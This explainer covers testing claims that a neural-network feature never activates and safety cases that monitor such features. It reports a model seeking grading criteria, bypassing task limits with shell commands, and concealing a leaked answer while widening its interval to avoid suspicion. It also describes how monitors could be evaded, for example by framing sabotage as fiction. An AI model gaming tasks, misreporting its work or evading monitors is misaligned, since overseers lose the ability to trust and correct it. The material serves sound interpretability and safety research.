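# Testing claims that a neural network feature never activates

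## What it means to say a feature never activates

In interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally, a feature is a unit that researchers read from a network's internal state. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly the feature responds at one point in one input. Many features have plain-language labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. A developer who has found a feature for something harmful may want to claim that the feature stays inactive on every input that matters, and some arguments that AI systems are safe rest on such claims. A single activating input refutes such a claim, so the natural test is to search for one.

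How much a search can show depends on which inputs "never" covers and what level of activation counts. It also depends on how researchers compute the activation, because two common methods can give different results for whether the same feature is active on the same text.

### Tokens, neurons, directions and dictionaries

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the list at each token as a running sum. Every layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token's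 list separately. This running sum, called the residual stream, is the internal state from which researchers most often read features. The state at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token.

The simplest unit to read is a neuron, a single number inside an MLP block. Claiming that a neuron never activates is awkward because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model: one neuron responds to web-page styling and to conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. A claim that such a neuron never activates would rule out all of those texts at once. Neurons can still be useful units. In tests of whether a model matches verbs to their subjects, Arora and colleagues accounted for almost all of the model's behaviour with about 200 neurons, a set as compact as the learned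 features they compared.

A direction is more general. It is a list of weights, one for each number in the state, and its activation is the weighted sum of those numbers. Any list of weights defines a direction, so the difficulty is choosing directions that mean something.

Researchers usually choose features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature, and its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of SAEs for the Qwen family of models, includes a dictionary of about 32,000 features for a state of 2,048 numbers, with versions in which 50 or 100 features are active at each token. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about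 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active at an average token. Almost every feature is therefore inactive at any one token, and the claim that a feature never activates is strong only because it covers every token.

Such a claim also applies only to the dictionary in which the feature was found. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same models from different random starting points and counted a feature as shared if another run contained one pointing in nearly the same direction. Among the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions, only 5% to 11% recurred in the five worst-affected models. Delisle and Tan traced most of this problem to a single dominant direction in the internal state and largely fixed it, but across whole dictionaries the share of recurring features stayed between 44% and 68%. Hu,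 Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude more generally that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. If a feature labelled "sabotage" is inactive in one dictionary, a retrained dictionary may split the same content between two other features that do activate. A feature's inactivity therefore doesn't show that the concept in its label is absent.

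### Computing the activation

An SAE encoder works in two steps. For each feature it takes a weighted sum of the state *h* and adds a constant:

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The result *z* is the pre-activation. An activation function then sets low values to zero, and what remains is the activation *f*.

A toy feature shows why the choice of function matters. Suppose its strongest examples all concern hiding a change from an auditor. The state has three numbers, and the feature has weights (1.5, −1, 2) and constant −1. At token A the state is (1, 0.5, 0.25), so the pre-activation is 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. At token B the state is (2, −1, 0.5), so it is 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4.

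ReLU, the oldest of the common functions, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the toy feature counts as active at both tokens. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that ReLU often marks a feature as active when the thing it tracks is absent, because the pre-activation is then low but not always negative. They proposed JumpReLU, which turns pre-activations at or below a cut-off θ into zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Training sets a separate cut-off for each feature. With θ = 1.5, the toy feature is inactive at token A and has an activation of 4 at token B.

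*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values at each token and sets the others to zero. A feature can therefore be zero because other features are larger. Suppose *k* is 2 and two other features have pre-activations of 5 and 6 at token B. The toy feature's pre-activation of 4 is the third largest, so TopK sets it to zero. If only one other feature has a larger pre-activation at token A, TopK keeps the toy feature's value of 0.5. In this example, TopK makes the toy feature active at A and inactive at B, the reverse of JumpReLU.

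| | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU (θ = 1.5) | TopK (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Token B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

TopK and JumpReLU are both widely used. In a comparison of public dictionaries, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, list Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope as TopK, and both Gemma Scope releases and their own dictionaries for Qwen3 as JumpReLU. Under TopK, a change of wording can switch a feature on without changing its pre-activation, by lowering the pre-activations of competing features. During training, a variant called BatchTopK picks the largest values across a whole batch of texts, so a feature's activation on one text also depends on the other texts in the batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) removes this dependence after training by substituting a fixed cut-off.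 A claim about what a BatchTopK feature does on a given input makes sense only for this fixed form.

With a cut-off of 1.5, features with pre-activations of 1.4 and −6 both have an activation of zero, but the first is very close to activating. Tests for inactivity should therefore record pre-activations as well. Neurons in the Llama 3 models that Arora and colleagues studied are rarely at exactly zero, because the function inside the MLP block shrinks negative values instead of removing them. The model then multiplies the result by a second number, so a neuron can also take large negative values, which a limit on its maximum does not rule out.

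### Four versions of the claim

Write *f*ⱼ(*x*) for the feature's activation at token *j* of input *x*. The universal inactivity claim is then:

for every *x* in *S*, maxⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ *t*

Here *S* is a set of inputs and *t* is the threshold above which the feature counts as active. The definition uses the maximum over tokens because one active token makes the whole input a counterexample. Adding inputs to *S* makes the claim stronger, and raising *t* makes it weaker. The threshold *t* is separate from the cut-off θ, which is part of the dictionary. In a JumpReLU dictionary, a feature's activation is either zero or greater than θ, so every *t* from zero up to θ gives the same claim.

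The claim also needs to specify which positions the maximum activation is taken over. Text given to a model commonly starts with a special marker, and Delisle and Tan found 62 features in a Llama 3.1 dictionary that activate almost exclusively at that marker. Nothing precedes the marker, so the model's state there is the same for every input. Such a feature therefore counts as active on every input if the maximum includes the first position, and on hardly any if it does not.

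The broadest choice of *S* is every possible token string up to the longest input the model accepts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A program can assemble some strings that typed text would never produce, because converting them to characters and tokenizing again gives different tokens.

A narrower choice of *S* is all fluent text. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) measures fluency by mean cross-entropy, which is the average, over the tokens of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token. Predictable text scores lower than gibberish, so *S* can be the set of texts that score below some chosen value. The claim is still very hard to satisfy, because many of the features that Templeton and colleagues describe respond to discussions of a concept as well as to instances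 of it. If a deception feature behaves that way, a newspaper report of a fraud trial activates it even though the report itself is not deceptive.

*S* can also be all the inputs that the deployed model will receive. This set usually matters most for safety, but it is the hardest to describe because most of the inputs have not been sent yet. It also includes text that isn't fluent, since users paste in error logs and broken spreadsheets, and attackers send any string that works. The claim about all fluent text can therefore be true while the claim about deployment is false, or the reverse. Only the claim about every token string implies both.

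The remaining version replaces "never" with "rarely". It fixes a reference distribution, meaning a set of inputs together with their frequencies, and states that the activation rate is below some number *p*:

P(maxⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) > *t*) < *p*

This formula is in terms of inputs rather than tokens, and confusing the two can produce large errors. For example, if a feature is active on one token in a billion and inputs are a thousand tokens long, up to one input in a million contains an activation.

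### Finding and failing to find a counterexample

The claims about token strings, fluent text and deployment each apply to every *x* in a set *S*, so one exception makes such a claim false. To confirm an exception, someone has to run the exact token string through the original model and dictionary, with the activation function in its post-training form, and check that the activation exceeds *t*. The input must also belong to *S*. Any token string meets this requirement for the claim about every token string, but for the claim about deployment, whether the input belongs to *S* can be the only point in dispute.

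The claim that a feature's activation rate is below *p* allows exceptions, so one activating input cannot refute it. How strongly that input counts against the claim depends on how it was found. Suppose *p* is one in a million and a random sample of 1,000 inputs contains an activating input. If the claim were true, the chance of finding at least one in such a sample would be under 0.1%, so this is strong evidence against the claim, though not a disproof. By itself, a string built to activate the feature is almost no evidence about the rate, because it was not drawn at random.

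Failure to find an activating input proves none of the four versions. A search that tries a trillion ten-token strings has covered one part in 10³⁸ of them. Random sampling can support a claim about a feature's activation rate, more strongly with a larger sample, but it does not prove one. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both call a feature "dead" if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens, although the word suggests that it never activates on any input. By that standard, about 65% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, compared with 7% in a 16-million-feature dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained with a method meant to prevent dead features.

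Researchers can search for an input that activates the feature in several ways. A corpus scan runs a large body of existing text through the model and records where the feature activates. Prompt optimisation changes a text step by step to raise the feature's activation, usually guided by gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would alter the activation. In feature-level red-teaming, a person or AI agent writes inputs to test a hypothesis about what activates the feature. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses several AI agents to propose and refine such hypotheses for single neurons. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a language model a feature's description and asks for varied, natural sentences of 15 to 30 words that should activate the feature strongly.

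These methods reach different parts of *S*. Sentences written to be natural can refute a claim about fluent text, but they do not test the gibberish in the larger set. Standard prompt optimisation usually produces such gibberish, which Cardoso and colleagues describe as a jumble of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments. For some features in Gemma 2 2B, another Google model, their optimised prompts produced higher activations than any example from a corpus scan, so the highest activation in a corpus is not necessarily the highest possible.

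### One nonsense string, four claims

Suppose a parcel company runs an assistant that answers customers' messages. The toy feature about hiding changes from an auditor comes from a JumpReLU dictionary for the assistant's model. The cut-off is 1.5, and the company sets *t* at zero. An optimiser produces a ten-token string like "ledger }; onder ledger ~~ quiet unsee". At its last token, the internal state equals that of token B, so the feature's activation is 4. The string's mean cross-entropy is 11, and the company counts text as fluent below 5.

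| Claim about the toy feature | Does the string refute it? |
|---|---|
| Inactive on every possible token string | Yes |
| Inactive on all fluent text | No: the string scores 11, above the limit of 5 |
| Inactive on all inputs the assistant will meet | Only if the assistant meets the string |
| Active on fewer than one message in a million | No |

The claim about deployment is easier to falsify than the table suggests. If the assistant has a public web page and no filter stands in front of the model, whoever found the string can make the claim false by pasting it in. The claim about the rate would still be true, because one such message among 10 million is a tenth of the rate the company allowed for.

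The results in the table also depend on the settings. If *t* is 5 instead of zero, the string is not a counterexample to any of the claims, because an activation of 4 no longer counts. The same is true if the dictionary uses TopK and enough other features have higher pre-activations at the last token, because the toy feature's activation is then zero.

The company's definition of fluency also has a gap. Someone could put the ten-token string into a 500-token letter of complaint whose other 490 tokens average a cross-entropy of 3. The mean for the whole letter is (10 × 11 + 490 × 3) / 500 = 3.16, which is well under the limit, so the letter counts as fluent text. The surrounding words change the model's internal state, so the only way to find out whether the feature still activates is to run the letter through the model. If it does activate, the claim about fluent text is false too. To keep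 such letters out of *S*, the company would have to limit the cross-entropy of every short stretch of text, not just the average, and its claim would then cover fewer real customer messages.

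## Safety arguments that rely on inactive features, and where they set the threshold

The parcel company in the last example set its threshold at zero without giving a reason. A safety argument needs a reason for its threshold, because the same activations can count as inactivity under one threshold and as a warning under another. It also needs an explanation of why the feature's inactivity is evidence of safety.

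Roger Grosse outlined an argument of this kind in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which appeared on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2024. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular environment. ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, for models that might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. Such a model might also sabotage tests of its safety. Grosse presents the three sketches as hypothetical examples, not company policy, and says that none of them fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

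### Rolling back a model when a feature activates

The first sketch relies on interpretability. The developer trains an SAE or something similar, identifies the features that matter for sabotage, and monitors them during deployment. If high-concern features, such as those representing the intent to carry out a harmful plan, activate more than a handful of times in internal or external deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

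Features of moderate concern are a problem only in some contexts. A model may represent deception while role-playing a shady car salesman or playing a party game such as Mafia. An activation alone therefore does not justify a rollback, and someone has to examine the session.

The argument's first premise is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine its overseers without triggering the feature monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session. The second is that the monitoring has found nothing serious. If both are true, the model has not committed sabotage.

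The second premise is weaker than a universal inactivity claim. Developers measure the feature's response to real inputs as they arrive, so they don't have to predict its response to inputs that nobody has sent yet. This monitoring helps only if there is time to act between the first activation and the harm. If a single session can cause lasting damage, a rule that requires a handful of activations will trigger too late. Developers then need a reason, before release, to expect the feature to stay inactive, and searching for activating inputs is one way to get it.

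### Evidence that sabotage needs the feature

Grosse would test the monitoring on model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove a feature's contribution from such a model's internal state and check whether the misbehaviour stops. In a red-blue game, one team builds a model that can misbehave in a specific context without setting off the tests, and the other team tries to catch it. Developers would also strengthen or weaken features to see whether the model behaves differently when it represents its situation as a test.

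On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* accepts that ablation gives some evidence about which features contribute to sabotage, but doubts that it can show a feature to be necessary. Some unknown combination of features might produce the same behaviour, and a more capable model would presumably have more ways to do it. Another commenter points out that the sketch has only three model organisms, and estimates a roughly one-in-three chance that the monitoring fails completely in deployment after succeeding on all three. That worry is reasonable, because a method that fails on a third of misaligned models still passes three independent tests about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. This calculation also assumes that the deployed model comes from the same population as the three test models, which nobody has shown.

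A more favourable commenter in the same discussion would want researchers to find, without much tuning on the test cases, a feature that is necessary for misbehaviour in every case across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms. The commenter would then be more than about 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular sabotage attempt by an ASL-4 model, but doubts that anyone will find such a feature.

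A model might also keep a feature inactive on purpose. Grosse considers it implausible that a model could manipulate its own activations without a training signal, but notes that a real safety case would have to justify this claim. One commenter suggests asking Claude models of different sizes for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, a test researchers could already run. A model that did well would have written about the bridge with the bridge feature nearly inactive, and a monitor for sabotage might miss sabotage in the same way.

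DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the first premise on existing models. In their scenario, Secret Agenda, a model gains an advantage by lying, and models from every family they tried lied. The features that an automatic labeller had named "deception" rarely activated during the lies, and steering more than 100 deception-related features (adding to or subtracting from them while the model writes) did not stop the lying. A monitor built on those labels would have recorded inactivity while the model was lying. In a second scenario, about insider trading, patterns across unlabelled features separated deceptive answers from compliant ones, so in that case the feature dictionary contained the information. These results are strong evidence against choosing features by their labels, but weaker evidence against Grosse's sketch, which would also require researchers to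 show that the chosen features cause the behaviour.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early survey of safety arguments developers might use, rates arguments from interpretability as moderate at best because it is difficult to rule out that the method works at too coarse a resolution and has missed the reasoning it was supposed to find. The same concern applies to arguments that rely on inactive features.

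### Learning a feature that normal use does not activate

The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill raised the problem of how to find features of high concern in the first place. Dictionary learning, the general name for methods such as SAEs, generally learns only features that occur on some of its training inputs. If no training text involves an intent to carry out a harmful plan, a feature for that intent never helps to reconstruct the model's internal states, so training does not produce one. But a feature of high concern has to be nearly always inactive in harmless use, or the rollback rule would remove every model. A dictionary trained only on harmless use may therefore lack the feature, and the monitor would then report nothing, whatever the model did.

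So the feature has to come from somewhere else, and Goldowsky-Dill suggests several sources. Developers could train the dictionary on the model before safety training, or on a version trained only to carry out tasks as an agent, and hope that the features carry over. They could also run the finished model on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, as Fabien Roger did in work on "coup probes", which detect attempts to seize control. However, a model that is reading about a plot may be in a different internal state from one that is plotting.

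The most direct approach is to prompt the model to behave badly, but Goldowsky-Dill thinks this probably can't be enough, because a model fit for release should refuse to take catastrophic actions even when told to. Prompting might work if a separate filter normally blocks such prompts and the developers switch it off. Developers could also disturb the model's internal state until it misbehaves, a technique that has uncovered hidden behaviour in deliberately backdoored models. It is unclear how a dictionary learned from disturbed states would apply to the undisturbed model.

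All of these routes depend on transfer: a feature learned in one setting must respond to the same thing in another. Goldowsky-Dill expects that researchers can gather enough evidence to think transfer likely, but that high confidence will be difficult to reach. Testing transfer requires realistic misaligned models. Researchers can make a model misaligned by poisoning its training data, but it is much harder to build a convincing model that schemes on its own. They could wait to catch the first real one and study that, which Goldowsky-Dill calls a risky game. Transfer is easier to test for features of moderate concern. For example, developers can learn a deception feature from the car salesman and then check whether it activates when a model vouches for code in which it has hidden a backdoor.

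Two pieces of work give partial evidence that features do transfer. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* trained SAEs on a model, then fine-tuned the model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, which made it misbehave more widely. It then took the difference between the two versions' average internal states on the same prompts and compared it with the original SAEs' dictionary directions. Features for villains and gaslighting were among those that grew stronger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a similar comparison at OpenAI, which begins by selecting the features whose activations differ most before and after a problematic fine-tuning. Both show that comparing a model with its fine-tuned version can reveal relevant features. But villains and gaslighting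 are common in ordinary text, so we would expect an ordinary dictionary to contain features for them. Neither comparison tests the case that worries Goldowsky-Dill, a feature with no harmless examples to learn from.

Grosse replied that finding features of high concern is indeed an open problem and may turn out not to be achievable. Single features may be too poor an indicator of bad intent, in which case developers could monitor circuits (groups of features that work together) or a rule over several features. Grosse's example is an alarm that goes off when a harmful-plan feature is active and the features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. With *A* for the activation of the first feature and *B* for that of a fiction feature, the alarm condition is:

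*A* > *t*₁ and *B* ≤ *t*₂

Sounding the alarm only when the harmful-plan feature is above *t*₁ and the fiction feature is below *t*₂ would remove many false alarms from novels and role-play. However, a model that presents real sabotage as part of a story would escape detection, because activating the fiction feature would suppress the alarm. Lowering *t*₁ makes the monitor more sensitive, while lowering *t*₂ makes it less sensitive. Anyone testing the rule should therefore search for harmful behaviour with both features active, as well as for inputs that set off the alarm.

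### Percentiles in the monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's safety-case work later turned from hypothetical future models to existing ones. In a 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic recalled that having to ask which interpretability evidence was available, or soon would be, dramatically changed the team's focus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to a limited set of partners in April 2026, describes the kind of monitoring system that had become practical by then.

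Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts to identify features for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), evaluation awareness and distress. Researchers added features they had noticed in individual transcripts. During the later stages of training, they periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation on each one. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline dropped those in which the feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning clusters.

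This worked as a way to find misbehaviour. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched a file system for the criteria for grading its work, which it eventually found. In another, features for stealthy investigation and security bypass activated when the model got around the limits of a web-browser task by opening an application finder and running shell commands. In a third, the model had no tool for deleting files because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing activated as it did so.

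A percentile rule can't show that a feature is inactive, though, because it compares transcripts only with one another. Suppose the calibration set has 10,000 transcripts and the threshold is the 99th percentile, so that only the top 100 activations exceed it. If new transcripts resemble the old ones, the rule flags about 1% of them, whether the model behaved perfectly in all of them or badly in many. Now suppose the model misbehaved in 300 of the 10,000, and the feature was most active in those 300. Then 200 of them fall below the threshold, so an unflagged transcript can contain both a strong activation and the behaviour the feature represents.

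The rule gives odd results for rarely active features, which matter most to Grosse's argument. If a feature is active in only 40 of the 10,000 calibration transcripts, its 99th percentile is zero. A monitor that flags values above that threshold will flag every activation, however weak, and one that also flags values equal to it will flag every transcript. Monitoring more features also produces more flags. With 50 independent features, each flagging 1% of transcripts, the share of transcripts with at least one flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, so much of the selection depends on the later sorting. These are not faults in a system for choosing which transcripts to read first, which is how Anthropic used the rule.

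Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic draws a conclusion from inactive features. Developers had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote a search query that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reports that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, and takes this as a sign that the broad search was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly once the answer appeared.

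Later activations in the same transcript make this more persuasive than inactivity alone, because they show that the dictionary could represent cheating in that context. Still, Anthropic doesn't state what level counted as active, and the monitored features would also be inactive if the model had a plan to cheat that they don't capture. The conclusion covers only one moment in one transcript, so it doesn't support a claim that the features would stay inactive on other inputs.

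### Zero, a share of the maximum, or a change in behaviour

An inactivity claim needs a threshold with a fixed meaning, and there are three obvious ways to set one. The parcel company's feature for hiding a change from an auditor shows how much their results can differ. Suppose the company has run 10,000 past conversations through the model, and the feature was active in 300 of them, with a maximum activation of 12. In separate tests, the company artificially raised the feature's activation and found that at 3 or above, the assistant left changes out of its log more often. Five new conversations then arrive, and the assistant does something wrong only in the third.

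| Conversation | Highest activation | Above zero? | Above half the observed maximum (6)? | Above the level that changes behaviour (3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks where a parcel is | 0 | No | No | No |
| A customer jokes about auditors | 1.8 | Yes | No | No |
| The assistant alters a delivery record and leaves this out of its log | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A customer pastes in a news report about accounting fraud | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
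| A customer orders the assistant to falsify a log, and it refuses | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of zero is the strictest, but weak activations may mean very little. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, write that one problem with SAEs is that small activations don't seem interpretable. The activation of 1.8 in the second conversation might have nothing to do with concealment. Zero is also impractical for this feature under a rollback rule. At a rate of 300 in 10,000 conversations, a company that tolerated five activations would reach its limit after about 170 conversations.

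A threshold of half the observed maximum excludes the joke, but it also excludes the only conversation in which the assistant hid something. A feature's highest activations need not come from dangerous cases, and here they come from a newspaper and a refusal. The maximum also depends on which inputs the company ran. If a prompt optimiser finds a nonsense string with an activation of 30, the threshold rises to 15 and the feature counts as inactive in all five conversations, so finding a stronger activation makes the feature look safer.

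Setting the threshold at a share of the feature's maximum activation, such as half, also creates a logical problem. If the maximum comes from the same inputs that the claim covers, the input that produced it always exceeds the threshold, so any feature that activates at all fails the test. If the feature has never activated, its maximum is zero, and a share of zero can't serve as a threshold. A share of the maximum makes sense only if the maximum comes from a separate set of texts that the company chose because they contain the concept. The claim would then be that ordinary inputs never bring the feature to, say, a tenth of the level that real examples of concealment produce.

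A threshold set at the activation level where behaviour changes has the clearest connection to safety, because it is based on what the model does. Researchers look for this level by steering the model at a range of strengths and measuring how often it misbehaves at each one. Anthropic ran such experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview, using a transcript in which the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour and only strong steering led to refusals. Anthropic interprets these results to mean that the feature represents both the forbidden action and its wrongness,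 and that the wrongness has the stronger effect at high levels.

The dangerous levels of a feature can therefore lie in a middle range. Suppose the parcel company's assistant conceals more at levels from 3 to 8 and refuses above 8. A claim that the feature stays below 3 would still rule out every dangerous level. But a search that keeps only the highest activation can mislead, because it would report the refusal at 10 and discard the conversation at 4 in which the assistant altered the record. Researchers who use a behavioural threshold should keep every input above it and look at what the model did.

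The behavioural level is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic gives steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual-stream vector, so a tester has to convert it into an activation. If that average is 100 and the feature's direction has length 1, a strength of 0.03 adds the same amount as an activation of 3. But Anthropic adds the vector at every token, whereas a natural activation may last for only one, so the same activation can have a much smaller effect in ordinary use. Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. A threshold measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, and the parcel company would have to repeat its tests after each update.

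The company should choose its threshold before it sees the results of the search. If it already knows that the altered delivery record scored 4, it could set the threshold at half the maximum, and the one conversation in which the assistant hid something would count as inactive. It should also publish the highest activation it found, because with a threshold of 3, a highest activation of 2.9 supports the claim much less than one of 0.

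## Scanning text and finding no activation

A highest activation of 0 means little until we know how much text the company searched, and what kind. The usual search is a corpus scan, and researchers call a feature dead if it never activates during the scan. This is the most common inactivity claim in interpretability research, but researchers rarely make it with safety in mind. They count dead features because each one takes up space in a dictionary without helping to describe the model's internal state.

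Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate in 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their 1-million-feature dictionary, 35% in the 4-million-feature one, and 65% in the largest, which therefore had almost 22 million dead features.

Other researchers define "dead" differently. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as dead if its activation stays at or below a small value throughout a window of 10 to 50 million tokens. It also notes that counts based on a single training batch often mark features for rare concepts as dead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, suggests that a feature with an activation rate below 0.01% may count as dead. A feature just under that limit would activate about 1,000 times in Templeton and colleagues' sample.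 *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) counts a neuron in an image model as dead if its maximum activation is below 0.01, and in one model every neuron in the tested layer fell below that limit.

The size of the sample matters as much as the definition. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10 million, scattered at random. A scan of 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of missing it, and a scan of 50 million has less than a 1% chance.

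### Features that are dead because of training

Many dead features result from how researchers trained the dictionary. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 77.4% of the features in a standard dictionary for Qwen3-8B were dead. Tripling the dictionary's size raised the share to 89.4%. Scoring features by the angle between their direction and the model's state, which removes the effect of the state's length, lowered the share to 28.2%. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes another change in training that reduced the share from about 20% to nearly zero in two smaller models.

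One cause is visible before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares identical SAEs on different models and finds almost no dead features for the language model GPT-2, but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. In some models, a few of the numbers in the internal state are very large on every input, so the average state μ is far from zero. The pre-activation then splits into a fixed part and a part that depends on the input:

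*z* = (*w* · μ + *b*) + *w* · (*h* − μ)

If the fixed part is −40 and the other part stays between −5 and 5, the pre-activation never rises above −35. A feature that points away from the average state is therefore dead from the beginning. This bound is better evidence of inactivity than a count of zero because it shows how far the feature is from activating. But the range from −5 to 5 also comes from a sample of text, and an unusual input could move the state outside it.

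Researchers label features by looking at texts that activate them, so a feature that has never activated has no label. Safety arguments concern a different kind of feature, such as one that activates on examples of sabotage but stays inactive in ordinary use. The share of dead features in a dictionary is almost no evidence about whether such a feature will stay inactive, but the statistics of the scan are the same for both kinds.

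### Dead neurons in OPT and later models

Neurons are part of the model, so a badly trained dictionary can't explain dead neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens through OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The text came from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, maths problems, legal texts and medical abstracts. These models use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is often exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

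Voita and colleagues consider two explanations. The neurons may be unable to activate, or they may respond to patterns so rare that the sample contained none. The second is plausible because many live neurons in the same part of the network are very specialised. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, which are neurons that respond almost exclusively to a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". If a detector's word occurs once in 100 million tokens, the neuron has an 82% chance of appearing dead in a scan of 20 million. Because token detectors respond regardless of the preceding text, researchers could look for more of them by running each token in the vocabulary through the model once, but this would miss neurons that respond only to whole phrases.

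Voita and colleagues left the question open, and evidence from other models is mixed. *Sharing Matters* (2024) examined neurons that were inactive on single examples of a task, such as recalling facts, and found that fewer than 10% stayed inactive across all the examples. So changing the input can activate many inactive neurons, at least when they have been tested on only one short text.

*Aurora* (2026), by contrast, found largely the same dead neurons on four datasets of web text, code and maths. In Rnj-1, an open model with 524,288 neurons, about 5,630 were dead on each dataset, and 99.7% of all the dead neurons were dead on all four. If most of these neurons were specialised in one subject, switching from web text to code or maths should have activated more of them. The paper suggests that they are dead because Muon, the algorithm that trained the model, can give some neurons such small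 updates that they never learn to contribute.

However, "dead" in *Aurora* means that a neuron receives little training signal and has an average activation below 5% of the typical level in its layer. The average is a root mean square, so a neuron could reach 100 times the typical level on one token in 10 million and still average only 100 × √(10⁻⁷), or about 3%. The results therefore don't rule out rare, strong activations. They also don't cover very different inputs, such as an AI agent's logs or gibberish.

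A neuron that is dead in one version of a model may not stay dead in the next. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) points out that further training can activate it even if its own weights don't change, because changes to earlier layers alter the values that reach it.

### From no activations to a rate

A scan with no activations can still put a limit on the activation rate. Suppose the true rate is *p*, and researchers draw *n* tokens independently from the reference distribution. Each token has a chance of 1 − *p* of not activating the feature, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the rate at which an empty scan would be a one-in-20 event, set this to 0.05 and take logarithms:

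(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the rate were higher than 3/*n*, a scan of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no activations. Researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/*n*. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, since the true rate may be zero. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

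To see what such limits allow in practice, suppose the parcel company's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, each with 1,000 tokens. That is 10 million tokens a day, or 3.65 billion a year. The table compares it with a much larger service that processes a trillion tokens. The smallest scan in the table is the same size as the one used for some feature pages on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. That scan covers 16,384 excerpts of 128 tokens each.

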